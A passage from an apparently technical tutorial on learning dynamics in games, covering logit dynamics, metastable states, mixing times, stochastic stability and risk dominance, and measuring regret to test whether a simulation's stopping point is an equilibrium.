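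Modellers can also replace the uniform draw with one that suits their model. If a simulation has uncertain parameters, they can draw 1,000 sets of plausible values, run the process on each, and record how often it stops. A frequency near 63 per cent then has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. If 95 per cent of the runs stop, the model has some structure that independent payoffs lack, such as common interests or frequent ties, and the benchmark for random games does not apply to it.

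## What a metastable state is

Under exact best responses, a run that reaches a pure equilibrium can stay there permanently. If agents sometimes make mistakes, a run can instead stay at one outcome for a very long time and then leave it. In *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games*, Ferraioli and Ventre (2012) call this metastability, a term from physics, and describe the system's behavior on separate time scales. Over short periods, the system seems to be in equilibrium but explores only a small region of its possible states. Over much longer periods, it moves between such regions.

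### Best responses with mistakes

Logit dynamics is a common model of agents who make mistakes. At each step, one agent drawn at random chooses action y with probability

exp(βu(y)) / Σ exp(βu(z)),

where u(y) is the payoff that y would earn against the others' current actions, and the sum runs over all the agent's actions z. The number β is the precision of choice. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows its choice approaches an exact best response, with ties broken at random. Only the product of β and the payoffs matters, so doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling β.

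Suppose each agent in the keyboard game gets 3 at DVORAK/DVORAK, 2 at QWERTY/QWERTY and 0 at a mismatch, and that β = 3. Against a partner on QWERTY, the odds favour QWERTY by exp(6) to 1, or about 403 to 1, so a mistake has probability 0.0025. Against a partner on DVORAK, the odds favour DVORAK by exp(9) to 1, so a mistake has probability 0.00012. The mistake that loses 3 is about 20 times rarer than the mistake that loses 2.

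### One long-run distribution

Logit dynamics has exactly one stationary distribution in every finite game, however many equilibria the game has. *Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2010) gives a short proof. Every action always has positive probability, so the process can get from any profile to any other in n steps if each of the n agents moves once and picks its action in the target profile. The process can also stay where it is, so it has no fixed period. A finite Markov chain with these two properties approaches the same distribution from every start. The proof requires only that the formula give no action zero probability, so it also covers other kinds of mistake.

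In an exact potential game, the share of time that the process spends at a profile is proportional to exp(β × potential). "Exact" means that when one agent changes its action, the potential changes by the same amount as that agent's payoff. If two profiles x and y differ only in one agent's action, the formulas for the probability of moving from x to y and of moving back have the same denominator, because the other agents' actions are the same in both. The first probability divided by the second is therefore exp(β × (potential of y − potential of x)). If the process is at each profile with probability proportional to exp(β × potential), it moves from x to y as often as from y to x, so the distribution does not change.

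Physicists call these weights the Gibbs measure, where β is the inverse temperature. *Distributed Learning over Noisy Communication Networks* (2026) traces the modern use of logit dynamics in games to Lawrence Blume, who made the connection to physics explicit in 1993.

In the bridge game from the section on potential games, the potential is the negative of Rosenthal's sum. If β is 1 per minute of travel, the process spends about 94.6 per cent of its time at the better equilibrium, 4.7 per cent at the worse one and 0.7 per cent at the other two profiles. As β grows, the share of time spent at the profiles with the highest potential, called the stochastically stable profiles, approaches 100 per cent. *Airdrop Games* (2025) applies this result to token rewards for contributors.

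Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2012) point out in *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* that there is generally no simple formula for the stationary distribution outside potential games. A modeller then has to compute it from the transition probabilities or estimate it from simulation runs.

### How long the long run takes

In the keyboard game with payoffs 3 and 2, the payoffs serve as the potential. With β = 3, the weights are 8,103 for DVORAK/DVORAK, 403 for QWERTY/QWERTY and 1 for each mismatch. The process therefore spends about 95 per cent of its time at the better equilibrium and 5 per cent at the worse one.

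A run that starts at the worse equilibrium, QWERTY/QWERTY, leaves it with probability 0.0025 at each step, so it stays there for 100 steps with probability 0.78. When it leaves, it moves to a mismatched profile, from which it is about equally likely to go back or to go on to DVORAK/DVORAK. Reaching the better equilibrium takes about 810 steps on average, and returning takes about 16,200. An observer who saw only the first 100 steps would therefore conclude from most of these runs that the outcome is QWERTY, which accounts for only a twentieth of the long run.

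Stating how long this goes on requires a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all states. If a process is certain to be at QWERTY/QWERTY, its distribution is at distance 0.95 from the stationary distribution above, because the probability of being in some other state is 0 under the first and 0.95 under the second.

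The mixing time is the number of steps after which the process is close to its stationary distribution, whatever state it starts in. By convention, close means within a total variation distance of 1/4.

| β | Long-run share at DVORAK/DVORAK | Long-run share at QWERTY/QWERTY | Average steps from the worse equilibrium to the better | Mixing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 25% | 18 | 13 |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 112 | 124 |
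| 3 | 95% | 5% | 810 | 1,031 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 326,000 | 449,000 |

As β grows, the stationary distribution predicts the process's long-run behavior more definitely, but the process takes longer to reach that distribution. Auletta and colleagues argue that knowing the equilibrium is of little use when a process takes very long to reach it, because the process spends most of its time away from it.

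For potential games, they show that the delay depends on a barrier in the potential. Between any two profiles, consider the routes that start at the one with the lower potential and change one agent's strategy at a time. One of these routes dips least below the starting potential, and the barrier is the largest such dip over all pairs of profiles. When β is large, the mixing time grows roughly as exp(β × barrier). In the keyboard game, every route from QWERTY/QWERTY to DVORAK/DVORAK passes through a mismatch, where the potential is 0, so the barrier is 2. Each extra unit of β should therefore multiply the mixing time by about e², or 7.4, which roughly matches the table.

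In some games, making mistakes rarer can slow the process only up to a limit. Suppose every agent has an action that is at least as good as any other, whatever the other agents do. An agent with m actions then picks this one with probability at least 1/m whenever it moves. Auletta and colleagues use this to bound the mixing time by a number that depends on the number of agents and actions but not on β.

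That number can still be very large. In their example, every agent earns 0 if all of them choose action 0, and −1 otherwise. An agent's choice affects payoffs only when all the others choose 0, so the process reaches the all-0 profile almost by chance. With 20 agents and two actions each, the mixing time is above 262,000 steps when β is large.

### Measuring metastability

When the mixing time is longer than the period of interest, a modeller needs to describe how the process behaves before it mixes. For this purpose, Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2011), in *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games*, call a distribution (ε, T)-metastable if a process that starts from it has a distribution within total variation distance ε of the starting one at every step up to T. The stationary distribution meets this condition with ε = 0 for every T.

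The pseudo-mixing time is the number of steps the process takes to come within ε of the metastable distribution from a given set of starting states. If that set includes every state to which the distribution gives positive probability, the process then stays within 2ε of the distribution for another T steps. Every distribution is metastable for some ε and T, even if only for one step or with ε = 1, so calling a distribution metastable means little without giving the values of ε and T. A useful metastable distribution has a small ε, a large T and a pseudo-mixing time far shorter than T.

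If every run of the keyboard game with β = 3 starts at QWERTY/QWERTY, the first step moves the distribution by a distance of 0.0025, which is the probability of leaving. Each later step adds at most the same amount, so the distribution moves by at most 0.25 in 100 steps. The actual distance is 0.12, because many of the runs that leave soon come back. After 100 steps, 78 per cent of runs have never left, and 88 per cent are at QWERTY/QWERTY, including those that have returned.

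A run that starts at a mismatch reaches one of the two equilibria in one step, each with nearly equal probability. The half-and-half mixture of the two equilibria is also metastable, because any mixture of metastable distributions is. This mixture describes how a large set of runs divides between the equilibria, while each run stays at one of them.

Auletta and colleagues state that for such starts the process comes close to the stationary distribution within a few steps, however large β is. This is true only if the two equilibria have the same potential. In the example, the distance is still 0.45 after one step and takes about 1,160 steps to fall to 0.1. Their main conclusion still holds, because the process quickly approaches a metastable distribution from every start. From a mismatch, though, that distribution is the half-and-half mixture.

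Their simplest example is a chain with a middle state and two side states. From a side state, the process moves to the middle with a small probability, say 1 in 1,000, and otherwise stays. From the middle, it stays with the same small probability and otherwise moves to either side with equal probability. After 693 steps, which is the mixing time, a process that started on the left is on the right with probability about 1/4, compared with about 1/2 in the long run. A process that starts in the middle, however, reaches its stationary distribution exactly after one step.

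Even then, a run that has just reached the left side will stay there for 1,000 steps on average. Pooling many runs that start in the middle gives the right long-run shares at once, but a single run watched for 500 steps will probably show only one side. So close agreement between pooled results and the stationary distribution isn't evidence that single runs move easily between the two sides.

The bottleneck ratio of a set of states is the probability that the process leaves the set in one step if it starts from the stationary distribution restricted to that set. It is also the distance that restricted distribution moves in one step, so a set with a small ratio always has a metastable distribution. If the set holds at most half of the long-run probability, the mixing time is at least 1 divided by four times the ratio. For QWERTY/QWERTY the ratio is 0.0025, which gives a lower bound of about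 100 steps. The actual mixing time is ten times as long, so the bound can show that mixing is slow but may be far below the actual time.

### Many agents on a network

With more than two agents, how long the system stays in a metastable state depends on who interacts with whom. Suppose n agents each choose one of two equally good actions and earn δ for each neighbour who has chosen the same action. The potential is δ times the number of neighbouring pairs that match.

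On a complete network, where all agents are neighbours, moving from one unanimous profile to the other requires passing through an even split, which lowers the potential by n²δ/4. On a ring, where each agent has two neighbours, the first agent to switch loses both its matches, which lowers the potential by 2δ. Its neighbours then have one neighbour on each action, so the new action can spread without lowering the potential further. With 100 agents, the barrier is 2,500δ on the complete network and 2δ on the ring.

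Auletta and colleagues study the complete network with payoffs of 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, which is equivalent to a standard model of magnetism. The mixing time is exponential in n whenever β is above 1/n. But if β is at least 8 ln(n)/n and one action starts with a clear enough majority, the process very probably reaches unanimity on that action within n⁴ steps and then stays there for about n¹⁶ steps or more. If β grows faster than ln(n)/n as agents are added, the time it stays there eventually exceeds any power of n.

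With 100 agents and β = 0.37, a 58 to 42 split is a large enough starting majority. The n⁴ bound is then 100 million steps, but the actual time is far shorter. At this β, nearly every agent that moves joins the majority, so unanimity takes about 430 steps, the time needed to draw each of the 42 other agents at least once. After that, the probability that any agent leaves is below 1 in 10³¹ per step. No simulation will show the process leaving unanimity, although it is ergodic and in the long run spends half its time at each extreme.

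The theorem does not cover nearly even starts or smaller values of β. Ferraioli and Ventre covered most of these cases, and showed that for β between 1/n and ln(n)/n the process still quickly comes close to some long-lasting distribution from every start.

In a 2012 paper, Auletta and colleagues showed that on the ring with equally good actions, the mixing time is at most of the order of exp(2δβ) × n ln(n), so it is long only if β is large. In their work on metastability, they found that in this case the process reaches one of the two unanimous profiles within about n⁵ steps, and that the probability of each is close to the share of agents who started on that action, wherever they are on the ring. An agent at the boundary between two blocks picks at random, so the boundary is equally likely to move either way and the expected share hardly changes. If 30 of 100 agents start on the first action,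 about 30 per cent of runs end up unanimous on it.

If one action is better, meaning that an agent with one neighbour on each action prefers it, two adjacent agents on that action are enough to convert the whole ring, because each supports the other while their neighbours join. This takes on the order of n² steps. A single agent succeeds with probability about 2/3, since its two neighbours are together twice as likely as it is to move first. With d non-adjacent agents, the probability is at least about 2ᵈ/(2ᵈ + 1), or 97 per cent for five. Early chance moves can therefore determine a metastable outcome when few agents hold the better action, but they have little effect when several do.

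### Metastable without a stable state

A process can be metastable without staying at any one profile. Auletta and colleagues show this with a game in which n agents choose between two actions, and each earns 1 if they all agree and 0 otherwise. Unless all the other agents agree, an agent earns 0 from either action and picks at random. A run that starts in disagreement therefore moves among profiles in which the agents disagree, and leaves most of them with probability one half at each step.

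The probability distribution over profiles nevertheless settles quickly. After on the order of n ln(n) steps, the process is almost equally likely to be at any of the 2ⁿ − 2 disagreeing profiles. It stays close to this distribution for a number of steps proportional to 2ⁿ, because only 2n of those profiles are one move away from unanimity.

With 20 agents and β = 15, the process spends 86 per cent of its time in the long run at the two unanimous profiles, but a run that starts with the agents in disagreement takes around half a million steps to reach one. Until then, a search for a profile where the run stays would find nothing. Only a summary of the profile is stable, such as the number of agents on the first action, which fluctuates around ten.

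A process can mix slowly and still have no such description. Ferraioli and Ventre construct potential games in which no metastable distribution provides one as the number of agents grows. They also show that one exists for every starting profile if the profiles can be divided into sets that the process leaves quickly and sets that it leaves slowly but mixes in quickly, so that its distribution soon stops depending on where in the set it began. A run then either begins in a set of the second kind or soon enters one. They prove that potential games meet this condition if the potential keeps roughly the same shape as agents are added and β is not too large. The limit on β is lower when the largest difference in potential between neighbouring profiles is greater.

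### Behaviour that looks similar

A run at an exact equilibrium without mistakes can produce the same output as a metastable run. In the keyboard game with β = 6, the process stays at QWERTY/QWERTY for about 163,000 steps on average, so 94 per cent of runs that start there show no change in 10,000 steps. Exact best responses would also show no change, but because the probability of leaving is zero without mistakes, a longer run would not reveal anything new. Code can also hide this difference, because many programs draw random numbers in steps of about 10⁻¹⁶ and so cannot reproduce the exit probability of 1 in 10³¹ on the complete network.

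A plot can also look flat when a process is slowly approaching a single outcome, as on the long path in the section on potential games. That process makes steady progress and never returns to a profile it has left. A process at a metastable equilibrium gets no closer to leaving as time passes, so after 1,000 steps at QWERTY/QWERTY, the probability of leaving at the next step is the same as it was at the start.

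A best-response cycle can last forever without a slow time scale. With logit agents and a large β, play in matching pennies keeps cycling, but its distribution comes within 1/4 of the stationary distribution after only two steps. The increasingly long stays of fictitious play in Shapley's game look more like metastability, but past play determines their length, whereas the length of a metastable stay is random.

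An equilibrium that depends on how agents break ties need not be metastable. When agents make mistakes, the process may leave such an equilibrium quickly and spend most of its time in a cycle. In the three-action game of Hart and Mas-Colell, a run at the pure equilibrium c/c stays there if agents never switch away from a best response. But the first agent earns 1 against c whatever it plays, so a logit agent in that position picks among its three actions at random. When β is large, the process returns from c/c to the matching-pennies loop after about six steps on average, and it spends nearly all of the long run in that loop.

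A quasi-stationary distribution describes where a process tends to be, given that it has not yet left a chosen set of states. Auletta and colleagues note that such a distribution can be metastable but that a metastable distribution need not be quasi-stationary. The half-and-half mixture in the keyboard game, for example, is metastable but not quasi-stationary. A single mismatched profile has a quasi-stationary distribution, since a run that has not left the profile must still be there, but this distribution is not metastable because the process leaves almost at once.

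The difference affects which runs a modeller should count. If the keyboard game starts at QWERTY/QWERTY with β = 3, about 8 per cent of runs have never left that state after 1,000 steps. A modeller who keeps only those runs gets a quasi-stationary picture in which every agent uses QWERTY. Among all runs, only 31 per cent are at QWERTY/QWERTY at step 1,000.

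## Which equilibrium small errors select, and how long it takes

Dean Foster and Peyton Young proposed in 1990 to choose between equilibria by using a process's long-run distribution, which is unique when agents make rare mistakes. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if its share of that distribution does not shrink to zero as the mistake rate does. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, and Young, in a separate paper that year, found such equilibria by counting the mistakes needed to move from one equilibrium to another.

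### Counting mistakes among ten agents

Suppose ten agents each choose an action, "safe" or "risky", play it against the other nine and earn the average payoff. The payoffs come from Weidenholzer's (2010) survey, *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*.

| | Against safe | Against risky |
|---|---|---|
| Safe earns | 3 | 2 |
| Risky earns | 0 | 4 |

At each step, one agent drawn at random plays its best response, but with probability ε it picks the other action by mistake. If k of the other nine agents play safe, safe earns (18 + k)/9 and risky earns (36 − 4k)/9, so safe is the best response when k is at least 4.

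If everyone plays risky, four mistakes are enough to reach the equilibrium where everyone plays safe. Each remaining risky agent then sees four safe agents and switches when its turn comes, as long as the four do not switch back first. If everyone plays safe, it takes six mistakes to reach the risky equilibrium, because a safe agent gains by switching only when at most three of the others are still safe.

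When ε is small, the process thus leaves all-risky at a rate proportional to ε⁴ and all-safe at a rate proportional to ε⁶. In this example the long-run odds of all-safe over all-risky are exactly ((1 − ε)/ε)² to 1, which is 81 to 1 when ε is 10 per cent and 9,801 to 1 when it is 1 per cent. Only all-safe is stochastically stable, although every agent would earn more at all-risky.

### Risk dominance

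John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called an action in a two-action coordination game risk-dominant if it is the best response to an opponent who plays each action with equal probability. Safe is risk-dominant because it earns 2.5 against such an opponent, while risky earns 2. Risky is payoff-dominant, meaning that its equilibrium gives every player a higher payoff.

Risk dominance determines how many mistakes it takes to leave each equilibrium, because it determines how many others must play an action before an agent switches to it. An agent prefers safe once more than two fifths of the others play it. In a large population, about two fifths of the agents must therefore err to leave all-risky, and about three fifths to leave all-safe. A risk-dominant action always has a threshold below one half, so its equilibrium is easier to enter than to leave. In very small populations, rounding can remove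 this difference. With four agents, both transitions in this game take two mistakes, so both equilibria are stochastically stable.

With more than two actions, the corresponding condition is ½-dominance, which requires an action to be the only best response whenever opponents play it with probability at least one half. Weidenholzer reports that such an action is selected in a large enough population, but many games have no such action.

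Adding a useless action can change which equilibrium small errors select. In an example based on work by Chongmin Kim and Kam-Chau Wong, a third action always earns −90, so no agent would choose it on purpose. Against an agent playing it, safe earns −60 and risky earns −30. If all ten agents are playing safe and one picks the third action by mistake, risky becomes the best response for the other nine, and they may all switch before that agent corrects itself. Leaving all-safe now takes one mistake, while leaving all-risky still takes four, so small errors now select all-risky.

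Which equilibrium is selected also depends on how agents adapt. The survey describes models in which agents copy whoever earns most, or can leave partners they do poorly with. These models often favour the payoff-dominant action. In *Inertial Coordination Games* (2024), payoffs depend on past play and on a lasting factor that agents learn about privately, and the risk-dominant action prevails in the long run only if agents learn slowly.

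### Least-cost trees

With three or more equilibria, the easiest route between two of them may pass through a third, so comparing them in pairs is not enough. Suppose a game has equilibria X, Y and Z, and these are the fewest mistakes needed to get from one to another.

| From | To X | To Y | To Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 2 | 4 |
| Y | 2 | – | 2 |
| Z | 5 | 3 | – |

A tree rooted at Z gives each of the other equilibria one outgoing arrow, and following the arrows always leads to Z. A tree's total is the sum of the mistakes on its arrows. The smallest total for a tree rooted at Z is 4, using X → Y and Y → Z. The smallest totals for trees rooted at X and at Y are both 5, so Z is stochastically stable.

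The method comes from Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell. In a Markov chain that can get from any state to any other, the long-run probability of a state is proportional to a sum over all trees rooted at that state, where each tree contributes the product of its arrows' probabilities. A tree that needs c mistakes contributes a term of order εᶜ, so the tree with the fewest mistakes dominates the sum when ε is small. In the example, the long-run probabilities of X and Y shrink in proportion to ε.

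Finding a minimum-resistance tree is quick once the resistances are known, but *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) points out that the number of points in the graph generally grows exponentially with the size of the system. Many games don't require the full tree. *Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017) notes that the lowest-resistance escape from each equilibrium is often enough to identify the one selected. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) likewise compares two escape resistances to find which equilibrium risk-sensitive agents will select.

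### Radius and coradius

The tree does not show how long the process takes to reach the selected equilibrium, but two measures introduced by Ellison (2000) in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability…* can bound that time. The radius of an equilibrium is the smallest number of mistakes that can take the process out of its basin of attraction. The coradius is the number of mistakes needed to reach the equilibrium from the worst starting point. If the radius is larger than the coradius, the equilibrium is the only stochastically stable one, and the expected time to reach it grows no faster than ε^(−coradius) as ε shrinks.

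All-safe has radius 6 and coradius 4, so the wait is at most of order 1/ε⁴. Exact calculation for the ten agents gives the following averages.

| Rate of mistakes | Long-run share of time with at least five agents on safe | Steps from all-risky to all-safe | Steps from all-safe to all-risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.8% | 560 | 45,000 |
| 5% | 99.7% | 5,100 | 1.8 million |
| 1% | 99.99% | 2.2 million | 21 billion |

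The plain coradius can overstate how hard an equilibrium is to reach when the process can stop at other equilibria on the way. In the three-equilibrium example, Z has a radius of 3 and a coradius of 4, so it fails the test. But a process moving from X to Z can stay at Y for any length of time between the first two mistakes and the last two. Ellison's modified coradius therefore subtracts the radius of each equilibrium passed on the way, here 2 for Y. This leaves 2, which is below 3, so Z passes the test and the wait is of the order of 1/ε² instead of 1/ε⁴. Ellison illustrates this with a mouse that evolves into a bat by two mutations, which happens much faster if the animal with only the first mutation can survive.

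The test is sufficient but not necessary. When it fails, a modeller has to go back to the trees.

### How long a large population takes

In the safe–risky game, the number of mistakes needed to leave all-risky grows with the population. With 100 agents who all meet one another and err 5 per cent of the time, leaving takes 40 mistakes, and the average wait is about 10²⁶ steps, which is too long for any simulation to show it.

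*Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) raised the problem of how long selection takes and argued that it depends on who meets whom. History largely determines play in large populations where everyone meets everyone, but when agents meet only a few neighbours, the selected equilibrium may emerge soon enough to matter.

Suppose the 100 agents stand on a ring and each plays only its two neighbours. A single mistake can spread because one safe neighbour out of two is a larger share than the threshold of two fifths. The first mistake comes after 20 steps on average and, as on the ring in the previous section, spreads about two times in three. If it spreads, its cluster would cover nearly the whole ring in roughly 5,000 steps, or 50 turns per agent, even if no other cluster formed.

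More generally, if each agent has k neighbours on each side, k adjacent mistakes are enough to start the spread, while leaving all-safe takes at least one mistake for every k + 1 agents. Weidenholzer concludes that the risk-dominant equilibrium is selected if there are more than (k + 1)² agents, with a wait of order 1/εᵏ regardless of population size.

#### Other networks

*Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models* (Montanari and Saberi, 2008) extends the comparison to general networks. Under logit dynamics with very large β, the time to reach the risk-dominant equilibrium from the worst starting state grows like exp(2βΓ), where Γ depends on the network.

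Calculating Γ involves converting the agents to the risk-dominant action one at a time. The score after each conversion is the number of links between converted and unconverted agents minus, for each converted agent, a bonus reflecting the action's advantage. The best order of conversion is the one with the lowest peak score. Γ is that lowest peak for the part of the network where it is highest.

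| Network of n agents | How Γ grows with n |
|---|---|
| Ring, k neighbours on each side | At most 4k², whatever n is |
| Grid or other network with only short links | Bounded |
| Small world, few long links | At least like log n / log log n |
| Small world, many long links | In proportion to n |
| Random network, same number of neighbours for all | In proportion to n |
| Everyone linked | Like n²/4 |

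A small world is a grid with some extra links to distant agents. The results showing slow convergence hold only when the action's advantage is not too large. On the random network, for instance, Γ is bounded again if the advantage is big enough.

Convergence can therefore be slow even when each agent has few neighbours. On a grid, a compact block of converted agents has few links to the outside relative to its size, so once it is large enough it keeps growing. In a random network, the block's neighbours are scattered, and most of them still see a majority of their own neighbours playing the old action. Long links speed up the spread of disease, by contrast, because one contact is enough for infection. Jin, Ok and colleagues add in *On the Impact of Global Infomation on Diffusion of Innovations* that agents who also respond to the whole population's behaviour converge more slowly, whatever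 the network.

The wait can be long even when Γ is bounded, because when β is large, even the first switch by an agent whose neighbours all play the other action takes extremely long. Montanari and Saberi's result describes how the wait depends on the network when mistakes are vanishingly rare, which is a different regime from a simulation where agents make mistakes a few per cent of the time.

#### More noise

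*Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection* (Kreindler and Young, 2011) studies that regime for agents who all meet one another. It measures noise by the initial error rate, the probability that a logit agent picks the new action when everyone else is on the old one. The expected time until a majority has switched stays bounded for any population size if this rate is above a critical value, but grows exponentially with the population if it is below.

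Their equation for a very large population puts the critical rate for the safe–risky game at about 6 per cent. With an initial error rate of 10 per cent, half the population plays safe after about 7 turns per agent and 90 per cent after about 11. At 5 per cent, the population settles with about 10 per cent of agents playing safe, and that share has to reach about 25 per cent by chance before the rest follow. This barrier multiplies the wait by about 3 for 100 agents and by tens of thousands for 1,000.

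These 100 agents escape far sooner than the earlier ones, who also started with a 5 per cent error rate, because logit agents make mistakes more often when those mistakes reduce their payoff less. When 30 per cent of the population plays safe, a logit agent plays safe about a third of the time, while an agent with a fixed error rate still does so only one time in 20.

Kreindler and Young find that selection is fast for any payoff advantage, however small, when the initial error rate is about 12 per cent or more. However, the better action may then win only a modest majority. At that threshold, if players who mismatch earn nothing, an action that pays 1 per cent more than the old one settles at about 63 per cent of the population.

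Kreindler and Young put typical waits at 20 to 50 turns per agent for initial error rates of about 5 per cent, similar to those in Ellison's simulations of local interaction. When everyone meets everyone, waits are this short only if the new action's payoff advantage is large enough. Their later paper, *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* (2012), derives a bound for any network: fewer than 80 turns per agent on average if the error rate is at least 5 per cent and the new action's payoff is at least 150 per cent higher.

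The results on convergence time are compatible because they study different conditions. Ellison compares two ways for players to meet, Montanari and Saberi take the noise to zero, and Kreindler and Young keep the noise constant while the population grows.

### When mistakes depend on the state

All the counts so far assume that mistakes become rare at the same rate in every state. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, showed that if the rates can differ between states, small mistakes can lead to any long-run distribution that the process could have without mistakes. For any model of how mistakes affect play, some arbitrarily small mistake rates bring the process arbitrarily close to that distribution in the long run. Any strict equilibrium, one where every agent has a unique best response, can therefore be selected.

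Their example has the same threshold of two fifths as the safe–risky game. They argue that agents at the better-paying equilibrium have little reason to experiment because they already earn the highest payoff available, while agents at the other equilibrium may experiment in the hope of earning more. Suppose the mistake rate is ε near all-safe but εᵃ near all-risky. With ten agents, the probability of leaving all-risky is then of order ε⁴ᵃ and the probability of leaving all-safe is of order ε⁶, so all-risky is selected if a is above 3/2. If ε is 1 per cent and a is 2, the long-run odds are about 10,000 to 1 in favour of all-risky.

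If mistakes near all-risky are rarer only by a constant factor, the equilibrium selected as ε goes to zero stays the same. But a simulation has a fixed ε, so the factor can still affect how much time agents spend at each equilibrium. For example, if ten agents err 1 per cent of the time near all-safe and 0.1 per cent of the time near all-risky, they spend roughly equal time at the two, even though all-safe is still the equilibrium selected in the limit.

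Local interaction is one way to keep the risk-dominant equilibrium selected when error rates vary by state. Weidenholzer describes a reply by In Ho Lee, Adam Szeidl and Akos Valentinyi in which the number of mistakes needed to leave that equilibrium on a ring grows with the population, but the number needed to enter it does not. With ten agents and two neighbours each, one mistake is enough to enter and at least five are needed to leave. If the error rate is squared near all-risky, the one mistake needed to enter becomes as unlikely as two ordinary mistakes, which is still fewer than the five needed to leave.

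Bergin and Lipman concluded that researchers need a model of why mistakes happen. The obvious one is that mistakes with larger payoff losses are rarer, as in logit dynamics. In the ten-agent game, this again selects all-safe. Leaving all-risky takes four mistakes, with payoff losses of 18/9, 13/9, 8/9 and 3/9. Leaving all-safe takes six, and the losses from the first four are 27/9, 22/9, 17/9 and 12/9. Each of these four is larger than its counterpart, so all-safe is selected under any rule in which the probability of a mistake depends only on the payoff loss and falls as the loss rises.

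A laboratory experiment with people partly supports such rules. Michael Mäs and Heinrich Nax reported in 2016 that 96 per cent of decisions in a coordination game on networks were best responses to the others' current actions, and that people deviated less often when doing so meant a larger loss of payoff. But deviation rates also varied with the payoffs people had recently received, in a way that suggests trial and error. This resembles the dependence on satisfaction that Bergin and Lipman had in mind, so a rule based only on lost payoff does not answer their objection for human behaviour.

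In laboratory experiments too, the equilibrium people reach can depend on who plays whom. In *Coordination and local interaction* (1998), people who played a three-player game in fixed groups quickly settled on the payoff-dominant equilibrium, while those who played their neighbours around a circle eventually settled on the risk-dominant one.

In a simulation, the modeler chooses the rule for agents' mistakes and can change it. If replacing a fixed error rate with logit choice changes the selected equilibrium, the result depends on the mistake rule as well as on the game.

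### Predicting a run of fixed length

The selected equilibrium predicts where a run ends only if the run lasts much longer than the process takes to reach that equilibrium and the process seldom leaves it. Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof define fast convergence to include both conditions, so a growing population must reach the outcome quickly and leave it slowly.

In this example, the ten agents start at all-risky and the run lasts 10,000 steps. With a mistake rate of 10 per cent, practically every run reaches all-safe at some point, and about 99 per cent of runs end with a majority of agents on safe. With a rate of 5 per cent, roughly 85 per cent of runs reach all-safe within the 10,000 steps. With a rate of 1 per cent, about one run in 200 does, and the starting point is a far better guide to where a run ends than stochastic stability is.

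Random starts can hide this. If each agent chooses its first action by coin toss and then errs 1 per cent of the time, runs that start with at least five agents on safe almost always go to all-safe, and runs that start with at most three almost always go to all-risky. Runs that start with four go to all-safe about 60 per cent of the time. After 10,000 steps, about 75 per cent of runs are near all-safe and 25 per cent near all-risky. These shares depend on the basins of attraction and the coin tosses, whereas the long-run shares are 99.99 and 0.01 per cent.

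The average share on safe over all runs would be about three quarters, but hardly any run spends time in that state. *Analysis of these models* gives a similar case with 1,000 runs on a star network, where one agent is linked to all the others. After 5,000 rounds, the average share of one action was 50.33 per cent, but almost everyone was on that action in nearly half the runs and on the other in nearly half.

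## Testing whether the point where a run stopped is an equilibrium

A run can stop changing without having reached an equilibrium, because the agents may be unable to find an improvement that exists. Suppose an agent values an item at 0.50, its only rival always bids 0.41, and the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. If the agent is bidding 0.20 and tries only bids within 0.05 of that, it loses with all of them and keeps bidding 0.20, although a bid of 0.42 would earn it 0.08.

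A run may also stop short of equilibrium because the agents' steps have become too small. In the two-firm Cournot game, suppose both firms start at 0 and move a fifth of the way to their best response in the first round, a tenth in the second, and half the previous fraction in each later round. Their outputs settle at about 19.6 each, less than half the equilibrium output of 40. Each firm earns about 1,583 there but could earn about 2,520 by raising its output to 50.2 while the other firm's stayed the same.

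### Regret

The regret of a profile is the most that any agent could gain by changing its action alone. For a profile s, it is

ε(s) = max over agents i and actions a of [uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s)],

where s₋ᵢ stands for the actions of everyone except i. Regret is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else. A profile whose regret is at most ε is an ε-equilibrium, or approximate equilibrium.

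Every profile is an ε-equilibrium for some ε, so regret means little without the scale of the payoffs. If both Cournot firms produce 41, each could gain 2.25 by moving to 39.5, which is 0.14 per cent of its profit. At the point where the run with shrinking steps stopped, the regret is 937, or 59 per cent of profit.

### Searching for a better action

To test a profile, a modeller freezes all the agents but one, runs a new search for that agent's best action, and repeats this for each agent. The largest gain any agent makes by switching is the estimate of regret. The modeller freezes the others because, as Garrido-Merchán points out, an agent can treat them as part of its environment only while they are not learning. If they keep adapting during the search, the measured gain may come from their changes.

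When each agent has few actions, the search for a profitable deviation can cover all of them. Ten agents with five actions each have 9.8 million profiles, but only 40 single-agent deviations from any one profile.

With many actions, a search gives only a lower bound on regret, because it may miss the best deviation. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, trained a program to beat a frozen opponent and measured how much of the possible gain it found. In two small games, it found between 86 and 99.6 per cent. In a much larger poker game, it found 99 per cent against an opponent that played at random but only 69 per cent against one that always called. A simpler search based on poker knowledge found 65 per cent against the random opponent and 99 per cent against the caller. It is therefore worth running several kinds of search and keeping the best deviation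 found.

Trying a few strong strategies can miss larger gains that a search for a best response would find. In Leduc poker, a small game with a six-card deck, a near-equilibrium strategy won 0.72 per game against one of the agents that Timbers and colleagues trained, while exact best responses to the same agent won about 2.39.

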